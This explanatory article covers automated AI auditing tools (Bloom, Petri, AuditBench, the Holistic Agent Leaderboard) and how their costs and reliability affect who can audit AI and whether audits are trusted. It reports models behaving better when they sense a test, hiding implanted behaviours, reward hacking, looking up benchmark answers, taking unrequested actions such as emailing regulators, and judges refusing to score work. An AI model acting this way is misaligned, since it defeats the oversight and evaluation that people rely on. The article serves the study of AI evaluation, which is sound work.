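# How cheap automated evaluations change who can audit AI systems and how audits are trusted

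## What an AI audit involves and which of its costs have fallen

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, against stated claims or criteria. Other people rely on its conclusion, for example a hospital that wants to buy a chatbot, an insurer, or a regulator checking whether a company kept a promise. Such audits are long established for aircraft, medical software and company accounts, but much less common for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains do.

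Part of the reason is cost. An auditor needs tests, and a good test of how a language model behaves has usually taken researchers a long time to build. Language models can now do much of that work, with one model inventing the test and playing the user and another grading the answers. How much cheaper this makes an audit depends on the share of the work that goes into building tests, which is smaller than one might think.

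### Evaluations, benchmarks and audits

An audit might test whether a chatbot flatters users who hold false beliefs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes in a telepathic bond with a pet. A good reply is kind and keeps to the facts, rather than encouraging the belief, which the researchers call "delusional sycophancy".

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, Gupta and colleagues had a model play users with delusions in a hundred short conversations with each chatbot. They then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how far the chatbot reinforced the delusion. The result was the share of conversations that scored 7 or more.

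A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed or repeatable form and a scoring rule, meant for comparing systems. If every chatbot is tested on the same scenarios, or on scenarios generated by the same procedure, their scores can be compared. Anthropic, the AI company that released the test, published such a comparison of 16 models in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reinforced the delusion in 88% of conversations, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 2%.

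An AI audit involves more than a benchmark score. Suppose a company tells its customers that its chatbot does not encourage delusions. An auditor would treat the benchmark result as one piece of evidence. She would also examine the company's records and check whether the simulated users resemble real ones and whether customers get the same version she tested. She then has to decide how many bad conversations would make the claim false, and sign her conclusion.

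People in the field use "benchmark", "evaluation" and "audit" inconsistently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that some writers use "benchmark" for a single test and "evaluation" for the whole exercise. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to a company's non-public information. Such access is a sensible ideal, but this definition rules out audits by outsiders without the company's consent. A wider definition, which includes an outsider's examination of a public product, leaves open whether outsiders can audit a company against its will.

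### Six costs

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Dividing the work further shows more clearly where the money goes. The six costs are writing the test, running it, grading it, validating it, getting access, and taking responsibility for the conclusion.

Writing the tests has changed the most. Without automation, someone has to invent the pet owner with delusions of telepathy and ninety-nine people with other delusions, and decide what each of them says when the chatbot pushes back. With Gupta and colleagues' tool, a researcher describes the behaviour, perhaps adds an example or two, and a model writes the rest. The researchers conceived, refined and generated four such tests in a few days. They still chose and defined the behaviours themselves, and they describe checking that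 early samples matched what they meant to measure as the most hands-on part of the work.

The main cost of running a test is computation. This cost is small for short conversations but not for agents that work through long tasks with tools, as the accounts of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs such tests, show. People used to grade tests by reading transcripts, but a judge model (a model that reads a transcript and scores it) can now do most of that reading.

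Validation means showing that the test measures what it is said to measure (construct validity). This includes asking whether a psychiatrist would agree that a conversation with a score of 8 was harmful, whether the chatbot took the user for a novelist trying out a character, and whether it noticed that the user was fake. The International Network warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so. It also wants evaluators to compare the judge model's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Gupta and colleagues did a version of this by labelling 40 transcripts by hand.

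Models can also help with validation, up to a point. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models searched existing benchmarks for faults. On 50 questions from BIXBench, a benchmark of data analysis in biology, Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly matched 45.8% of the recorded faults when it saw only the test's definition. It matched 66.7% when it also saw summaries of how agents had handled the questions, though two other models did worse with the summaries than without. Every model missed the same fault under both conditions. The question used the phrase "frequency ratio" without making clear which ratio it meant. One missed question is weak evidence, but validation is meant to find this kind of ambiguity.

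The illustrative figures below show the effect on the total cost of an audit. They leave out the costs of access and of taking responsibility for the result.

| | Written by people | Written by a model | Writing free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $16,000 | $800 | $0 |
| Running and grading | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Validation | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| **Total** | **$20,500** | **$5,300** | **$4,500** |
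| Validation as share of total | about 20% | about 75% | about 89% |

When writing a test becomes twenty times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of not quite four. Further improvements in test-writing would save little, since even a free test costs $4,500 to use properly. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect that automation may lower some of the costs of audits in general, but that others will always remain.

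The table also shows that skipping validation now saves a larger share of a test's cost. When people wrote the test, skipping validation saved $4,000 out of $20,500, or about a fifth. When a model writes it, skipping validation saves the same $4,000 out of $5,300, or about three quarters. For $20,500, an auditor can now produce three validated tests or fifteen unvalidated ones.

### Access and responsibility

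An auditor with outside access tests through the public product or its programming interface, as any customer could. This works well for the pet-telepathy question because the behaviour shows up in ordinary conversation. An auditor with confidential access can examine non-public models, logs or documents, or talk to staff. She might learn that the company's own testers found the same problem a year ago, or that a more sycophantic version is in use inside the company. She could not learn either of these things by testing the public chatbot. *AI Certification* (2021) uses the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot identify without inside information.

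Automation does little to make this kind of access easier to get, since it depends partly on negotiation. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment relies on public information and public products. Companies that grant more access usually do so through individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor may publish. An auditor may therefore give up some independence in exchange for access. The information can also be dangerous if the wrong people get it. For that reason, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests of a model's internal workings. They think a private market under public oversight may handle tests of its outward behaviour more efficiently.

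The sixth cost, standing behind the conclusion, means deciding that the evidence is enough to support it and accepting the consequences of being wrong. A language model can draft the report, but it can't lose a licence or be sued, so whoever signs the report is still responsible for it.

### Why trust is a separate problem

Suppose an auditor does all of this well and reports that the chatbot rarely reinforces users' delusions. Most readers could not tell her report from one by somebody who ran the tool once and copied out the number. Waiting does not help much either, because if no scandal follows, the chatbot may be fine or the harm may have gone unnoticed.

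Economists call a product like this a credence good. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe markets in which the seller is an expert and the buyer often cannot verify, even afterwards, what she got. In their standard case, car repair, a mechanic replaces a gasket when the whole cooler needed replacing, and the car runs for a few days. They also recount an experiment in which 50 of 180 dentists recommended treatment to a patient who needed none. Like the mechanic who replaces only the gasket, an auditor can sell thin testing as thorough testing.

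Audits have another problem that car repair lacks, because the company being audited often pays for work that the public relies on. That company may be content with an inadequate audit. Stein and colleagues note that auditors chosen by the audited company have a reason to be lenient, so that it chooses them again. Apollo Research, which itself audits AI systems, predicted in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that there would be a race to the bottom in auditing costs if AI companies choose their own auditors.

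Even without that conflict of interest, careless work can drive out careful work. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made the argument with used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only for an average car. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains that sellers of good cars leave once their cars are worth more to them than the average buyer will pay, and the lemons remain.

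The car example can be applied to audits, using the costs in the table and some invented prices. A careful audit costs $5,300 and a careless one $1,300. Buyers would pay $8,000 for a careful audit and $1,500 for a careless one, but they can't tell them apart, and half the audits on offer are careless. A buyer will then pay at most the average, $4,750. The careful auditor would lose $550 on every job, so he leaves the market. Buyers come to expect careless work and offer $1,500, which still gives the careless auditor a profit of $200. This can happen without anyone lying. The careless auditor can sell at that price because writing tests has become cheap; the same work used to cost $16,500.

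Brundage and colleagues see a similar mechanism among AI developers, in which cautious companies pay for safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. But the comparison with used cars is limited, because auditors have reputations and can publish their transcripts.

Publishing transcripts is an attempt to signal quality, and *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic account of when signals work. In its model, employers can infer something about ability from a degree because less able people find it harder to get one. If everyone could get a degree equally easily, it would carry no information. The label "tested with an open-source auditing tool" fails as a signal because a careless auditor can earn it in an afternoon. Hand-labelled transcripts, printed next to the judge model's scores, are a better signal because an auditor who never did the labelling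 would have to forge them. But forgery is getting easier too. A long, well-organised methods section used to be some evidence of effort, and a language model can now produce one in minutes.

Signals that are hard to fake tend to involve someone other than the auditor, such as a court that can hold her liable or a second tester who repeats the work. Grades like the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to show readers how much the auditor took on trust.

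### Two expectations

Some expect cheap tests to let more people audit AI systems. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source toolbox that works on any large language model and uses an auditor model to probe it for deception, sycophancy and similar tendencies. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, calls automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every purpose. The International Network thinks automated tests will probably be among the first that new outside evaluators run.

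Cheap tests support this view more by making audits easier to check than by increasing the number of auditors. A sceptical reader can afford to repeat a cheap test, or have a rival auditor write a different test of the same claim, so the audit is no longer quite a credence good. Checking works best when an audit finds a fault. If an auditor shows that a chatbot congratulated a user on hearing his dog's thoughts, nobody has to trust her, because anyone with an account can try the same conversation. Apollo Research makes the related point that several independent audits are less likely to miss a danger than one.

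The other expectation is that cheap tests will produce a lot of weak evidence, even if everyone acts in good faith. Models write more and more tests, but people still do much of the validation, so the share of tests that anyone has validated falls. The choice of what to test may also shift. The International Network warns that automation steers testing towards whatever a machine can score easily, rather than what the evaluator wanted to know.

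Audit results also depend on how the tools are set up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested the effect of giving Petri's auditor model extra material. Access to a codebase in some cases reduced the amount of bad behaviour that the auditor drew out, and transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour brought no convincing benefit. An auditor who finds little sycophancy therefore can't be sure whether the result reflects the chatbot or her own set-up. Having others repeat the test helps less if they all use the same tool and judge model, because their audits can share the same blind spots.

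Companies mostly want favourable findings from an audit, which are the findings behavioural tests support least. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that such tests could at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, never that it is absent. It also warned that audits could create false confidence or help a company hide problems.

If the first expectation is right, outsiders with small budgets should be finding problems that companies missed or denied, and other people should be able to confirm the findings. If the second is right, we should see many published tests that nobody has validated, and auditors who win business by being quick and cheap.

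## Bloom and Petri: tests written and run by a model

Language models were writing tests for other models a few years before Bloom and Petri. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write the test questions.

Bloom and Petri, two open-source tools that began at Anthropic, automate more of the auditing work. Several groups have since tested the tools, so the evidence on how far to trust them is unusually good.

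### From a seed file to a percentage

A Bloom test starts with a seed, a file that describes the behaviour to be tested and fixes the settings. For delusional sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues wrote a one-sentence definition, added two real examples of sycophancy about health, set the conversation length to five turns and switched off the target model's reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then carried out the rest of the test in four stages.

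In the first stage, called understanding, Opus reads the description and examples and explains in writing how the behaviour arises and why it matters. Later stages reuse this explanation, partly so that Opus doesn't refuse to write about psychosis.

In the ideation stage, it writes the scenarios. For a scenario about a man who believes he hears his dog's thoughts, it would describe who he is, what he wants from the chatbot, the chatbot's standing instructions (its system prompt) and what a bad answer might look like. A diversity setting controls how many of the scenarios are separate ideas. At 0.2, fifty scenarios consist of ten ideas plus four variations of each, which is weaker evidence than fifty separate ideas.

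In the next stage, the rollout, Opus plays the dog owner, reads each reply and decides what to say next, so two runs from the same seed produce different conversations. Opus stops at the turn limit, or earlier if the chatbot has already shown the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the seed with any score.

In the judgment stage, Opus scores each transcript and rates other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was. A final pass over all the scores produces a written report.

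Bloom's main measure, the elicitation rate, is the share of rollouts that score 7 or more out of 10. The cut-off can mislead, because a chatbot that scored 6 every time would get 0%, while one that scored 7 every time would get 100%. Bloom can also report the average score, which would differ by only one point between those two chatbots.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 88% is a share of conversations that another model designed to draw out the behaviour. Nobody knows how often Gemini behaves this way with real users who have delusions. Comparing the 88% with Kimi K2 Thinking's 2% is more informative, because both models faced scenarios from the same seed.

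### Exploring with Petri

Bloom only works once somebody has named the behaviour to test. To look for behaviours that nobody has named, researchers can use Petri, which Anthropic released two months earlier, in October 2025. The user writes a short instruction in plain language, called a seed, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the target model. The auditor can invent tools for the target to use and make up their results. If an approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of qualities, such as deception and sycophancy, so that researchers can read the worst transcripts first.

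In early tests by Anthropic, Petri's auditor had models act as office agents in fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Few people would have thought to write a test for that, but once Petri has found the behaviour, a researcher can describe it in a Bloom seed and measure how common it is.

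Petri is poorly suited to measuring how often a behaviour occurs, because an auditor that keeps trying until something happens reveals little about how often it would happen unprompted. People still compare models on Petri's scores. In the first release, which covered 14 models and 111 seeds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that such scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other. Their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour at all, which is largely arbitrary.

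Small groups can now afford this work. Anthropic says that a researcher can test an idea with minutes of hands-on effort. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current manual for Petri, a full run of the default seeds takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" sum in model fees. *Audit tools of the trade* mentions an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 that used Petri as one component.

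### What the validation of Bloom established

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could detect differences they had planted, because nobody knows the true rate of delusional sycophancy in any chatbot and so they couldn't check Bloom's figures directly. They gave ordinary Claude models a system prompt that induced a quirk, such as flattery or a habit of defending inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the unaltered one, and repeated this three times. The judge could not see the system prompt. The altered model scored clearly higher for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

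So Bloom's scores do respond to the behaviour, but the test was easy. The altered models received the same description of the quirk that Bloom used to write its tests, and none had been trained to conceal the quirk. The difference between a model instructed to flatter and one without that instruction is also much larger than most differences an auditor cares about, such as whether a chatbot reinforces delusions in 2% or 5% of conversations.

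The researchers also tested the judge by comparing their own scores for the 40 hand-labelled transcripts with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 matched the researchers' scores most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that both sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.93.

The 0.86 correlation has several limitations. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four for each, so the figure is almost no evidence of how well the judge scores delusional sycophancy in particular. The researchers chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than a typical batch, in which most conversations are harmless. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which they acknowledge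 probably helped those two models come first. Finally, a rank correlation ignores any constant bias. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would still rank them perfectly, but many more would pass the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus agreed with people most in the low and high groups.

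Bloom also reproduced an earlier Anthropic ranking of four Claude models by their tendency to favour their own work. The researchers then varied the settings and used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the resulting rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples in the seed, but only 0.38 when they changed how long the evaluator model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the other three depended on a setting that few readers of a ranking would think to check.

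### How a decent judge misleads

A correlation also doesn't show how often the judge flags harmless conversations. For rare behaviours, this error matters most. For example, a chatbot might reinforce delusions in 2% of conversations. The judge might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the bad conversations, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 conversations, the judge would produce these results:

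| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces a delusion | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | **67** | **933** | **1,000** |

The judge flags 6.7% of the conversations, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are correct. The rest come from the harmless conversations, which are so numerous that even a 5% error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

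False alarms also hide differences between models. A rival chatbot with a true rate of 1% misbehaves half as often, but the same judge would flag 5.9% of its conversations. A buyer comparing 6.7% with 5.9% would probably consider the two chatbots equal. For badly behaved models the problem nearly disappears. If the true rate were 88%, the judge would flag about 80% of conversations, and more than 99% of the flags would be correct. Automated judges are therefore least reliable for models that behave well, which include most of the models that companies want certified.

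An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate: (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the same 6.7% flagged share implies a true rate of only 0.8%. Telling a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 6% would take roughly 2,000 harmless conversations labeled by humans, so the auditor would again have to pay for validation.

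Reading the 67 flagged transcripts is a quicker remedy. It takes about a day and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the two missed cases among the 933 that passed. Anthropic likewise says Petri is most useful to people who combine its scores with careful reading of the transcripts.

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the table. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested SimpleAudit, a similar tool. It was built mainly at Norwegian research institutes for organisations that must run everything on their own computers. The smallest judge model missed 44% of the conversations that a GPT-5 judge had rated as severe failures, and two larger local models missed about 10%. Because the reference ratings also came from a model, the study doesn't show how any of these judges would compare with a human expert.

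Averaging scores from several judges makes them more reliable. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of chatbots' conversations with simulated help-seekers, had four models score each conversation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.71 for a single judge and 0.91 for the average of all four. Averaging cancels errors that the judges make independently, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding they all share, for instance about what a psychiatrist would consider harmful.

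### The auditor's share of the score

Anyone can regrade a finished transcript with a different judge. The auditor model's influence is harder to undo, because the auditor determines which conversations take place.

Gautam and colleagues measured both influences by running every combination of target, auditor and judge. The target explained 0.52 of the variation in scores, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. (Each figure excludes the variation that the other two explain, so they need not add up to 1.) The target reassuringly matters most, but the auditor and judge also matter a good deal. They argue that much of the judge's share cancels in a comparison of two targets, because a strict judge is strict with both. The auditor's share does not cancel, and a very capable auditor model made even the safer targets fail, which erased the differences between them.

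Petri passed the same checks. Its general score for concerning behaviour almost perfectly separated safety-trained models from copies whose refusals the researchers had removed. The difference between these models was large and deliberate, as it was with Bloom's quirks.

Gupta and colleagues saw similar effects in Bloom. One of the models they altered grows steadily more cheerful as a conversation goes on. It scored about six points above the ordinary version with most models playing the user, but only one point above with GPT-5, so an auditor who chose GPT-5 would have nearly missed the difference. The choice of model to write the scenarios also mattered. In a test of political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

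In October 2026, *Audit tools of the trade* showed how much a score can vary when only the auditor's reading material changes. The researchers ran Petri with two auditors and two targets to test for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task. In some runs the auditor could consult a real codebase. In others it could read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark and a summary of that benchmark. The scores below are averages on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, mostly over 20 runs.

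| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Real codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the bottom row, the score ranges from 1.3, nearly the lowest possible, to 9.1, even though the target, auditor and judges stay the same. Without falsifying anything, a company could pick the set-up that makes its model look best, or a critic the one that makes it look worst.

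Most of the rise in the last column also appeared when the auditor received only the benchmark summary, without transcripts. This suggests the summary gave the auditor a better idea of how to tempt the target. The rise disappeared when the researchers described the same behaviour in other words. The drop with the codebase was more robust and recurred in three of the four pairs with different scenarios and a different codebase.

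*Audit tools of the trade* offers two explanations for the drop, which the experiment cannot separate. The codebase may have constrained the auditor and made it less inventive, in which case the low scores reflect cheating that the auditor missed. Or the target may cheat less when a task looks like real work, in which case the low scores are closer to the truth and the original ones were inflated.

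### When the model notices the test

The second explanation is a case of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they notice a test.

If models behave better when they suspect a test, good scores become much less reliable than bad ones. For example, a coding agent might cheat on 20% of tasks when it takes them for real work, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of audit runs, the audit will find cheating in 4% of them. An agent that is never suspicious and cheats on 4% of tasks would get the same score, although it cheats on real work only a fifth as often. But if an agent cheats in 30% of audit runs, its real rate is at least that high, because suspicion can only have lowered the figure.

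This reasoning assumes that suspicion makes models behave better, but sometimes it seems not to. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar built Gram, a Petri-style tool for testing agents based on Google's Gemini. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that sabotage in Gram's tests fell to nearly zero once the scenarios became more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. So a bad score can also be an artefact of the test. Anyone can read the transcript of a bad result and see whether the scenario was absurd, but a transcript of impeccable behaviour looks the same whether or not the model noticed the test.

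Anthropic first measured the problem by counting how often models mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. For Petri 2.0, it rewrote the seed scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together these changes cut the rate by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. But the rewritten scenarios placed the temptation later, among routine material, and some models overlooked it. Those models showed less unprompted initiative because they never reached the risky situation.

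A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) therefore showed a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit. Their measure, the realism win rate, is how often the judge gets it wrong. If the judge could not tell audits from real use, the rate would be 50%.

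In results reported in March 2026, ordinary Petri audits scored 4.6%, meaning the judge spotted the fake about 19 times out of 20. The score rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Both scores are averages over 50 audits, ten for each of five reward-hacking scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The target's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Awareness of being tested may not have been distorting the result, or a score of 32.8% may still be too low to change how a suspicious model behaves.

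Real materials are not enough if the scenario is implausible. In a scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Real conversations with harmful requests also looked like tests to the Claude judge. A model that mistakes real harmful requests for tests may behave the same way in both, which would make the audit more accurate than the win rate suggests.

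In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues introduced critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts a message and a copy of the target model explains what looks fake about it. The auditor then revises the message, and the copy picks the most convincing version. They also built Dish, which runs the target inside software that programmers use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, while the auditor controls the inputs. Critique refinement raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the stronger Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In a separate set of runs, the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook the unimproved audit for real use 66% of the time. More capable models, which most need testing, seem to be much harder to fool.

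In the more realistic audits, concerning behaviour rose for both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The researchers traced much of this to the style of the scenarios. Standard Petri audits tend to make the harm obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses. When the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually, Sonnet often went along with it, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's poor scores had come largely from dramatic acts nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, which the subtler scenarios never triggered. The standard audits therefore made Sonnet look better than the realistic ones did, and GPT-5.5 look worse. Comparing the two models does not cancel these errors, so Petri's advice to trust relative scores has limits.

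The method also has drawbacks. Longer ordinary audits using a similar amount of computation turned up more bad behaviour, though in less realistic conversations. The method's audits drifted from their instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. A copy of the model under test helps to design the test, which a scheming model could exploit, though the researchers saw no sign of this. People checked only one of the study's measures, spoken awareness, against their own labels, on 65 transcripts. The realism win rate is based on ratings by models.

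### Looking for something that is certainly there

Bloom's quirky models showed their quirks openly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a particular country. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

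The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 30.9% when it also had transcripts Petri produced from its default seeds. The transcripts helped with some behaviours, such as deferring to users' mistaken views, which the investigator caught in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it caught a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the default seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage.

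Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the investigator, which used them too little, failed to pick out the relevant results, or drew no conclusion from the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It is a reason not to judge an auditing tool by its best demonstrations, since the auditor still has to recognise what the evidence means.

The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings and let the target continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two tools worked similarly. One asked the target to write the user's side of the conversation, and the other supplied the first words of the target's answer. All three need more control over a model than companies usually give outsiders. According to the Petri manual, many leading models no longer allow users to write the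 start of an answer. Outsiders auditing a closed model are therefore mostly limited to ordinary chat, which failed in almost two thirds of the runs.

These percentages don't carry over directly to real audits. The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and a current one would probably do better. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when they used documents describing the behaviour, but its advantage over plain chat largely disappeared when they used example conversations and their stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Still, AuditBench has a known answer, which ordinary audits lack, and it shows that an automated auditor's failure to find anything may be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

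### A new owner for Petri

By spring 2026, Anthropic had used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute used it too. But Anthropic owned the tool, and its own model had ranked first in Petri's first published comparison. Competitors had little reason to accept that ranking, even though no evidence suggests that Anthropic tilted it and the code was open to inspection.

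In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation software, so that others would see Petri's results as "neutral and credible". The third version, released at the same time, incorporates Bloom and includes Dish as an add-on. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade publication, linked the move to a wider debate about whether AI companies should control the tools that assess their products.

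Whoever maintains a tool can drop an awkward scenario or soften a scoring rule, and small changes like these are hard to spot from outside. Since the transfer, Anthropic can no longer make them alone. Gautam and colleagues make the same argument for independent ownership. They say that rerunning an audit with a stronger auditor is a genuine check only if the vendor does not control the tool.

Most of Petri's seeds presumably still date from Anthropic's time, since its last release had 181 and Meridian Labs' version has "over 170". They reflect what Anthropic's researchers worried about, so a hospital or a housing agency would have to write its own. The seeds are public, which lets outsiders check them but also lets developers train on them. Gupta and colleagues raise a related concern that Bloom's tests may end up in future training data and make models better at recognising them.

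The sample commands in Petri's manual use Claude models as both auditor and judge. A user can replace them by changing a few words, but many people will copy the example. The evidence on whether judges favour their own output is mixed. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), judges gave lower concern scores to output from their own exact model than other judges did. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, two of the four judges slightly favoured their own model, Claude was neutral, and DeepSeek's model marked its own conversations down. The obvious precaution is to use a panel of judges from different companies, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0.

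Independent auditors still depend on AI companies for the models that run their audits. In *Audit tools of the trade*, the researchers wanted to use Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge, but it too often refused to score transcripts, so they replaced it with a panel of three open models. OpenAI's systems also blocked some of the GPT-5.6 auditor's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, and the researchers had to leave part of their data out of the analysis. Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that companies may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. Auditors can avoid such blocks by running open models on their own hardware.

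## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: the price of running tests on agents

When Petri tests an agent, the auditor model makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. This keeps the test cheap, but it can't show whether the agent writes working code or books the right flight. Checking that requires giving the agent real software and paying for every step it takes.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, keeps a detailed public record of what it costs to test AI agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. HAL uses nine existing benchmarks, in which agents fix bugs, reproduce published research, browse the web or help an airline's customers. Its software runs an agent on hundreds of rented computers at once, so a benchmark that would take weeks if its tasks ran one at a time finishes in hours. The software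 also logs every call to the model and its price. Each leaderboard entry pairs a model with a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions), because the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

The team also had language models search the transcripts. The search revealed behavior that a final score doesn't show. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card.

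### Why agents cost more than chatbots

A chatbot reads a question once and answers it, but an agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually rereads the whole record of its work. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), over 50 steps the model reads 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 2.55 million in total. At $15 per million, the price of Claude Opus 4.1 in HAL's accounts, the reading alone costs about $38, compared with 3 cents for a single question of 2,000 tokens. AI companies discount text that the model has already read, so the real gap is smaller, but long tasks still cost far more than short ones. The cost also depends heavily on the model, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents per million, the same reading costs about 26 cents.

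HAL initially spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per rollout. Prices vary widely. The figures below come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 Hugging Face article by the EvalEval Coalition, which works on AI evaluation. A run here means one agent going through the whole benchmark once.

| Benchmark | Tasks in one run | Cheapest run | Most expensive run |
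|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 | $77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer-service requests | $0.31 | $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web research | $7.80 | $2,829 |

Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of HAL's Online Mind2Web evaluation because they estimated that the run would cost about $20,000.

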